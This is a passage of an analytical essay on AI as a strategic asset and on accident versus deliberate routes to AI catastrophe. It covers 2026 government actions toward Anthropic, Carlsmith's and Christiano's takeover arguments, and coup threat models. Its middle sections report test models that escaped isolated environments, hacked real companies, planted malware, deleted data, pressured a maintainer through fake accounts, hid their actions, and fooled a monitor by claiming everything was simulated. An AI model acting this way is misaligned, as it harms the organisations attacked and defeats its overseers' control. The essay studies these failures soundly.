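In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded more control over how it could use a model it already had. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology based on a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Amodei refused. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

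Amodei said at the time that officials had also threatened to force the restrictions out using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production. He called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The formula partly reconciles them, because an army can badly need a tool and still distrust the people who make it. Ding and Dafoe briefly describe a "poisoned-chalice logic", in which someone with access to an earlier stage of a supply chain can tamper with the product. The Pentagon feared something like this from an American supplier. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work.

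The outcome suggests that the Pentagon regarded frontier models in general as strategic and Claude as replaceable. OpenAI became a substitute almost immediately by signing its own contract for classified systems. The government dropped a supplier that set conditions, though it could have tried to take the company over.

The courts have since disagreed about whether it could do even that. In August a federal judge in California held that one version of the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another version, made under a different law. Two months later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case. If the California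 judge was right about the motive, part of the episode was meant to punish a critic and is weaker evidence about strategy.

### The executive order and the withdrawal of two models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to frontier models. Officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new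 models.

*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the order as a timid step by an administration whose priority was still to speed up AI. But the disclaimer in section 3(c) is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system by this order anyway, because he would have needed an existing law to rely on or a new one from Congress.

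Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department did rely on an existing law. It sent Anthropic a letter suspending access to the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national in the world. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans.

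The letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said it had watched a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If so, withholding Fable kept almost nothing from a foreign adversary. But this account comes from the company under restriction, and the government has not published its evidence.

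The legal basis was also shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a type of letter that confidentially tells one company it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to all foreigners. It is also doubtful that anyone had exported anything. Fable's users receive answers but never see the weights or the code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that a rival might train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules do not count releasing compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source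 code from it.

The Trump administration gave up a better tool for controlling access to AI models in May 2025, when its Commerce Department scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export control list. Thirteen months later, the department was trying to control access to two models with rules that did not mention them. This looks more like an improvised reaction to a scare than a settled policy of guarding a national asset.

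The controls lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department withdrew them on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He seems to have meant that the model suits the government, which is not the technical sense of the word. Anthropic promised to give officials more access before release and to warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks, according to GovCon Wire.

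### Is this a licensing system?

On 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead.

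Adam Conner recounts this in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. He thinks every developer has now seen what may happen to a company that does not cooperate. Conner writes as a critic, for a think tank opposed to the administration, but he allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision arbitrary and says it is unclear whether it came from concern about safety or dislike of Anthropic.

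Conner's label describes the effect well, since twice in one month a leading American laboratory could not offer its best model to the public until officials agreed. It fits the form less well, because a licensing system normally has a published standard and a way to apply, and the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing with allies would be strong evidence that the state treats AI as a strategic asset, because allies pose little threat of attack and the main reason to exclude them would be to keep an advantage.

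### A secret about encryption

The clearest case of AI laboratories and the state keeping something valuable from everyone else came in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that they had promptly told the American government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings.

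Knowledge of such a flaw fits the formula unusually well. It is important because whoever holds it might read other people's secrets, and it has a large externality because the laboratories would bear only a small part of the harm if the encryption failed. It also favours one nation, though only as long as no other nation has it. Officials had already adopted language that fits the formula. A government announcement on 2 December referred to discoveries by "American SI companies", where SI stands for Super Intelligence, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), an online news report.

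A more innocent explanation is that the companies were following standard security practice, in which researchers who find a dangerous flaw usually tell whoever can fix it and keep the details quiet until the fix is ready. The government also urged everyone to move quickly to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. That advice helps America's rivals protect themselves too, and an intelligence agency that mainly wanted to exploit the flaw would have had good reason to keep quiet. The companies argued that other laboratories could make the same discoveries. So the disclosure is good evidence that the American government now hears first about dangerous abilities, but poor evidence that it wants to use them as weapons.

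The laboratories and officials now work closely together. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the two groups coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets. But it was the companies that decided to run the tests, and they still own the models.

### Should the state own the laboratories?

Some writers think that private ownership of advanced AI cannot last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up could not protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that decisions about superintelligence should be made within a democratic chain of command. He thought the laboratories might join voluntarily, through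 something like the Pentagon's contracts with aircraft makers, and did not expect the government to seize them outright.

Later that year, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought examined merging Western efforts into a single project, and opposed it. One project might be easier to guard, and pooling chips might lengthen the American lead, but the project would also be a more tempting target, and China might respond by racing harder. They thought the effects on security and on the race could go either way. Their deciding concern was that a single project would put too much power in too few hands, while competing companies at least limit what any one of them can do.

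The events of 2026 weaken one argument for government ownership. The government got early access to models, delayed a release, had two models withdrawn and learned first about the encryption flaws, all without buying a share in a laboratory. A state that can get this much by asking or threatening has less reason to take on the cost and political fight of a takeover. But this influence is fragile, because it rests on contested readings of old laws and on companies that would rather cooperate than sue. If a court ruled against the government on export controls, officials who still wanted control would have to ask Congress for new powers or reconsider ownership.

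### China

China's leaders have called AI strategic for longer and more openly. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "Made in China 2025", a plan for ten strategic industries including robotics. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses more on use than invention, and calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This focus on use follows the infrastructure logic, which Ding and Dafoe consider the most important for AI. They expect the largest gains to come slowly as many industries adapt to the technology, much as factories took decades to make full use of electricity.

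China's chip policy aims to reduce the country's dependence on foreign suppliers. In 2024 the government and state banks put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a third national chip fund. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's AI chips. Like Churchill, China's leaders have to choose between better performance and a more secure supply. Nvidia's chips would help their companies build better models now, but Washington can cut off the supply. For at least some purchases, they have accepted slower progress in return for less dependence. They have also used other countries' dependence on China by requiring licences since 2023 for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips.

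China controls its AI companies more firmly than the United States does, though for a different purpose. Since August 2023 anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register the algorithm. Chinese regulation thus requires the kind of approval before release that Trump's order disclaims. But the rules deal largely with content, including political content, and a government with no foreign rivals might want them just as much. China's response when people and companies try to leave is stronger evidence that it treats AI as a strategic asset. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would review the American company Meta's purchase of Manus,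 a start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore.

Leading Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, both private companies, publish model weights that anyone can download for free, including the American armed forces. This counts against the strategic view, because China's government could certainly stop it and presumably would if it saw those weights as a strategic asset.

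China may have several reasons for letting its companies publish their models. Free models spread quickly through Chinese industry, which is an aim of the AI Plus plan. They also win foreign users for companies that might struggle to sell a closed model against stronger American ones. And a country that is behind gives away less by publishing, because its main rival already has something better. This last reason implies that the policy could change if a Chinese laboratory took the lead. Companies may stop publishing their best models before then for commercial reasons. Alibaba publishes many of its models but has kept some of its most capable ones closed.

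### Where the claim holds

| Asset | Strategic by the formula? | American treatment | Chinese treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Restricts exports and owns part of Intel, but allows some sales to China | Funds domestic makers and discourages some purchases from Nvidia |
| Model weights | Yes, while secret | Scrapped a planned export rule in 2025 | Lets companies publish them |
| Research staff | Teams more than individuals | Limits Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories | Has reportedly discouraged travel to the United States |
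| Frontier models | Mostly before release | Seeks early access, and forced the withdrawal of two | Requires approval for public services, mainly to control content |

Both countries treat AI chips as a strategic asset. The United States began treating frontier models that way in 2026, but the evidence covers only a few months and one administration. American officials acted mostly because they feared what the models could do to computer systems, which would be a reason to control them even without a rival. The export controls singled out foreigners, but they were too short-lived, and rested on too little published evidence, to establish a lasting policy of denying foreigners access.

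China treats AI as a whole as a strategic asset, along with the chips and people needed to build it, but it does not yet treat the models that way. If Beijing ordered its laboratories to stop publishing model weights, that would be the clearest sign that it had begun to see the models as something to keep from its rivals.

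## The argument that accidents will be the main route

A government that secures a frontier model for itself still has to keep control of it. On the accident view, some government or company will eventually fail to do so, and nobody will be able to undo the result. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split this claim into premises so that people could argue about them one at a time. Slightly rearranged, they are:

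1. Developers will build AI systems able to overpower human control.
2. Training will not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intended.
3. Tests will miss some of the failures.
4. Developers will deploy the systems anyway.
5. At least one failure will be too large to reverse.

Carlsmith's own version has six premises and covers the years up to 2070. He gave each premise a rough probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. He put 65% on such systems becoming possible and affordable, and 80% on strong incentives to build and deploy them. He put 40% on safe systems being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and 65% on some deployed systems seeking power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Finally, he put 40% on this growing until people permanently lose power, and 95% on that loss being an existential catastrophe.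 The total is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

By May 2022 he had raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. He called his estimate "highly-unstable", and changing only the two 40% figures to 80% each would indeed raise the original 5% to about 20%. Those two figures roughly match premises 2 and 5 in the shorter list, so the argument depends most on how hard alignment is and whether people can recover from a failure.

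### The case for each premise

Carlsmith begins with the brain, which has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Computers don't have these limits, so he thinks artificial systems very likely could learn, plan and communicate much better than people do. He doesn't assume a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant system. Many AI systems could compete with one another and still leave people with no power, just as chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run even though no one person rules it.

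The second premise concerns what training rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to score well. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended. Carlsmith gives the example of a developer who penalises a system for lying. The system might learn not to lie, or it might learn only to avoid lies the developer would detect, and the developer could not easily tell which.

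Carlsmith argues that a wrong goal is dangerous because power helps with almost any goal. A system that plans ahead therefore has a reason to acquire money and computers, and to stop people from switching it off.

Specialists disagree about how hard this is to prevent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, signalled strong disagreement.

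Tests might catch what training gets wrong, unless the system can tell that it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore says the whole argument requires some systems to know whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith adds that a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people would notice. Visible failures could become rarer as systems become more capable, even if their goals do not improve.

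Carlsmith expects a growing number of developers to deploy systems that are useful and have behaved well in tests, rather than systems that are obviously useless and dangerous. He expects some of these developers to be more cautious than others, and many to be under competitive pressure.

Carlsmith's last premise is about what he calls correction, in which people notice that a system is seeking power and stop it. This might be easy if a laboratory catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but much harder if the system has already copied itself to an unknown number of computers. Carlsmith also lists many obstacles for the system, which could be better than any human at some things without being able to do everything. It would need computing power, money and secrecy, and perhaps factories and robots, and it would face defenders with AI of their own.

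### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano made a much more urgent version of the argument in three talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026 (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

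He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He told the audience that most of them were more likely to die from "an AI accident" than from anything else.

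In a podcast interview the following week (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk of takeover within a year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. He thought no single current approach to alignment had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that developers' methods for assessing risk were probably too immature to show when things started to go wrong.

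Christiano disagrees with Carlsmith's 2021 figures on the probability of a takeover as well as its timing. If a takeover requires superintelligence, Christiano's estimates for development at full speed imply that superintelligence, if it arrived within the year, would have a more than 30% chance of taking over by the end of that year. Carlsmith's figures imply a chance of only about 10% once powerful systems are feasible and people have strong reasons to build them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was partly swayed by hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Those results are good evidence for the first premise but little evidence that the systems' goals are wrong. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking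 as a private citizen. He admitted that few people shared his view that laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms for now.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models they were testing had broken into real organisations' computers. OpenAI was first, on 21 July, after several of its models escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own test records, as McKerchar describes in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed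 another, which The Indian Express reported in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own, and in September published a detailed study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. All four began as routine exercises in which testers gave Claude a fictional scenario and asked it to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. They told Claude it had no internet access and, as is standard in such tests, left off the safeguards that stop released models from hacking. But an error in the set-up of the test environment, which an outside firm had built, left Claude connected to the internet. Claude then worked alone for 10 to 34 hours in each run.

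| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. |
| An internal research model | Decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet and broke into an outside system, but stopped when it realised that the system was real. |
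| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. |

Anthropic judged the incidents more harshly as the summer went on. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both poor operational security and the models' own behaviour. In September Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its beliefs.

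Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run, but it usually carried on when researchers repeated the run, so its restraint may have been luck.

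Anthropic identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to work with other AI agents or hide evidence.

Those reassurances don't cover a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer who maintained it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Field reports that Christiano, who described the case in his lectures, said the model also tried to hide what it had done.

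### Which premises the break-ins support

The third premise gets the most support. Anthropic had tested its models for misalignment before release, and the tests gave no warning of anything this severe. Its staff had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. That combination is now easy to test for, but nobody had thought of it in advance.

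The evidence for the second premise is weaker. The developers wanted models that would stop at the limits of an exercise, and training didn't reliably produce them. The models also collected passwords and access because these helped with the task, which is a small example of the behaviour Carlsmith predicts. But they were pursuing the goal the testers had set. Carlsmith's argument depends on systems that would seek power over people in pursuit of goals nobody gave them, and the four Anthropic incidents show no sign of that.

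Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 bears on the fourth premise. The company made two versions. The first practised on tasks meant to teach limits, including impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second skipped this training, and Anthropic also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment, though within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now thinks leaving out the training was a mistake. Carlsmith expects people to go ahead in this situation, when there is only a weak sign of danger and the product is clearly better.

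The break-ins barely affect the first and last premises, because breaking into an unprepared company is very different from defeating everybody who tries to stop a model. The public library removed Mythos 5's malicious software in less than an hour, and none of the models came close to resisting its developers' control.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Sociologists argued about why complicated technologies fail long before anyone worried about AI agents. Charles Perrow set out the more pessimistic theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The disaster came from a combination of fairly small faults.

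Perrow thought two features make such accidents unavoidable in the long run. The first is "interactive complexity", which means that parts of a system affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see at the time. The second is "tight coupling", which means that each step follows so quickly from the last that people cannot step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely spread far. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were built into such systems, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

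In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which seemed to prove Perrow wrong because they did dangerous, complicated work every day with very few disasters. The group found that these "high-reliability organisations" put safety ahead of output, treated small errors as warnings, trained constantly and kept people and equipment in reserve. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing.

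The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many close calls. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. The safety system had produced the danger, as Perrow would have expected.

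Perrow's theory predicts that AI laboratories will have serious accidents however conscientious their staff are. Large models are extremely complex in his sense, since even their developers cannot fully trace how they reach a decision. How tightly coupled they are depends on their use. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent that works for 34 hours on the open internet leaves people much less time to step in. The other theory predicts that a laboratory can avoid serious accidents if it adopts the right habits and pays for them.

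The Anthropic break-ins look a lot like Perrow's cases. The network setting was wrong, the usual safeguards were off and the exercise had no legitimate solution. The model had also trained largely in simulated environments, which may have made it quick to assume that it was in another one. None of these alone would have done much harm. Anthropic also found that one of its monitoring systems, itself an AI model, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the written claims that everything was simulated. The figure rose to about 50% when researchers hid those claims from it.

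Anthropic's later behaviour fits the Berkeley theory better. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases, published its mistakes and hired METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, to investigate. But an aircraft carrier repeats similar operations thousands of times, while a laboratory replaces its main product every few months. Its customers also want products that are easier to use. A laboratory would find it hard, though not impossible, to build a carrier's habits under those conditions.

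Neither theory was designed for a component that might work against its operators. If a future AI system tried to hide its faults, Perrow's pessimism would be better justified, because dangerous combinations of faults would no longer depend on chance.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think ordinary safety engineering and slow adoption will limit AI accidents. They argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations don't hand important decisions to an untested machine. A system has to prove itself on less important work first, and one that takes orders too literally would fail there. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

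Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that regulation and the market can make careless companies safer. Steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants were once very dangerous because their owners didn't bear the cost of accidents, and regulation made them bear it. In self-driving cars, Waymo had a strong safety record and did well commercially. Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks, and Uber had to sell the self-driving unit whose test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety partly explains these outcomes. They admit that the pattern didn't hold for social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product.

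Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI systems that only pretend to be aligned as an important but ordinary engineering problem, which developers can address by examining the inside of a model, using other AI systems to detect deception and adding further defences around the model. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the doubt. They consider nuclear war different because no amount of observation would show in advance whether it was going to happen.

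A serious objection to premises 4 and 5 is that the damage in 2026 was small, and that the developers found the failures and responded. After Anthropic's first disclosure, McKerchar argued that the incidents were mainly containment failures of a type security staff have known how to handle for decades. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents.

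Containment explains the other cases less well. OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. In the British test, the testers gave the model internet access, as many customers will, because an AI agent needs it to do business online.

The argument from slow adoption has a similar gap. It assumes that a system gets only the access people decide to give it, but during tests in 2026, models took access that nobody had offered. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They mostly have human attackers in mind, but a misaligned system that can hack would not have to wait either. They want governments to spend more on protecting hospitals, power grids and other weak targets, which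 would help against both.

They also sound less relaxed in the later essay, where they warn that the transition will not be smooth by default. In slides that share the original essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan judged that preparations for catastrophic risks were "on track". Another critic, in *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

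Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Their argument therefore can't show that accidents in general will stay small.

### Do small failures lead to correction?

A more modest objection applies even if AI is adopted quickly. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually, people should notice misaligned goals well before they become catastrophic. Developers would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same alarming way.

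Carlsmith calls early failures "warning shots" and agrees that they are valuable, but doubts that they will be enough. Developers may notice a problem and fail to solve it, for example by using a quick fix that hides the behaviour without changing the goal behind it. Some will also carry on anyway, because they think the risk is small or want the rewards. He compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the danger in the 1980s, yet emissions remained a problem decades later.

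Both sides can cite the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's disclosure of its failure led Anthropic to search its own records and find failures there. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists live monitoring, better-protected test environments and stricter controls on training among the changes that followed within weeks. But the break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August, having missed it in its first search in July.

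Anthropic's September study shows how much each repair left undone:

| Problem | What Anthropic changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Test environments reached the real internet | Strengthened the environments and set rules for outside firms | Useful agents still need internet access in ordinary work |
| Nobody stopped the runs | Added live monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly gets online | A separate monitor still accepted false claims that everything was simulated |
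| Tests before release gave no warning | Added tests modelled on the incidents | No known method reliably finds failures that nobody has imagined |
| Models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly | Fixed or removed flawed training tasks and expanded training in limits | Newer models did it less often but had not stopped, and the root cause was unknown |

The first two problems are ordinary engineering, and Anthropic dealt with them quickly. The last two are closer to the accident argument's concern, and Anthropic's progress on them is harder to judge. Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious software. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because the system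 running the test was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

The fall from 82% to about a third could mean that better training is working. Anthropic has some evidence for this, since a version of Mythos 5 with more training in limits showed less biased reasoning. But the newer models did harm only in runs where they had correctly stated that the situation was fake, so those runs don't show what they would do if they believed the target was real. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. If they noticed, the lower figures are the false reassurance that Carlsmith warned about, and developers could keep improving their scores without making the models any safer.

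## The argument that deliberate action will be the main route

Suppose developers fixed every fault behind the break-ins of 2026, so that AI systems did exactly what their operators wanted. On the accident view, most of the danger would then be over. On the strategic view, a large part would remain, because somebody would own an obedient system of enormous power and might use it against everyone else. Set out in the same way as Carlsmith's argument, the strategic argument has five premises:

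1. AI gives somebody a large enough advantage.
2. The people operating the AI keep control of it.
3. Somebody with access chooses to use the advantage.
4. Nobody else can stop them.
5. The result is a catastrophe.

How much each premise matters depends on what the person does with the AI.

### Four forms of deliberate catastrophe

A government with a large lead could disarm its rivals, or threaten to, and then dictate terms. The night attack on a rival's missiles was an attempt at this.

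A government that is behind might attack a rival's AI project before it produces an unbeatable lead. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND, a research organisation that advises the American military, lists data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves and individual researchers as possible targets. The methods could include missiles, hacking, sabotage and assassination. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash also ask whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself. Some specialists already want governments to plan for preventive action. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has urged American agencies to work out what intelligence would justify espionage or military strikes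 to stop China from reaching AGI.

AI could also help a state build a terrible new weapon, even if it had no general lead over its rivals. Martin sorts eight candidates by how soon they might arrive. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first, then autonomous drones, automated command systems and faster weapons research, and much later advanced nuclear arms, nanotechnology and weapons in orbit. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the example of North Korea in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. American officials think North Korea has a national bioweapons programme but only a limited ability to engineer organisms, and he asks what would happen if AI removed that limit.

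Finally, somebody could seize power inside a state. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to overthrow an established democracy. They think the most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

Terrorists and criminals may also use AI deliberately, but the strategic argument is not about them. A lone extremist who releases a virus is not trying to govern anyone, and a gang that hacks a hospital wants money. Someone can therefore reject the strategic argument without accepting the accident view. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, criticizes the idea of AI dominance in his chapter of the Perry World House collection, but he expects the worst dangers to come from individuals and small groups with new access to weapons of mass destruction.

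| Form | Advantage needed | Must operators control advanced AI? | Route to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming or coercing rivals | A huge lead, or a mistaken belief in one | Yes | Nuclear retaliation, or permanent rule over other countries |
| Preventive attack | Enough ordinary force to damage the rival's project | No | Escalation to a general war |
| State weapons | One very destructive weapon | For autonomous weapons, but not for a virus | Use in war |
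| Seizure of power | Enough AI systems to overpower the rest of the state | Yes, at least until the coup succeeds | Atrocities, or a dictatorship that nobody can remove |

### How large the advantage could be

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could, within a few years, give one country a military lead like the one an American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and destroyed Iraq's army, then the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, each year would bring at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years in AI would match the coalition's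 lead.

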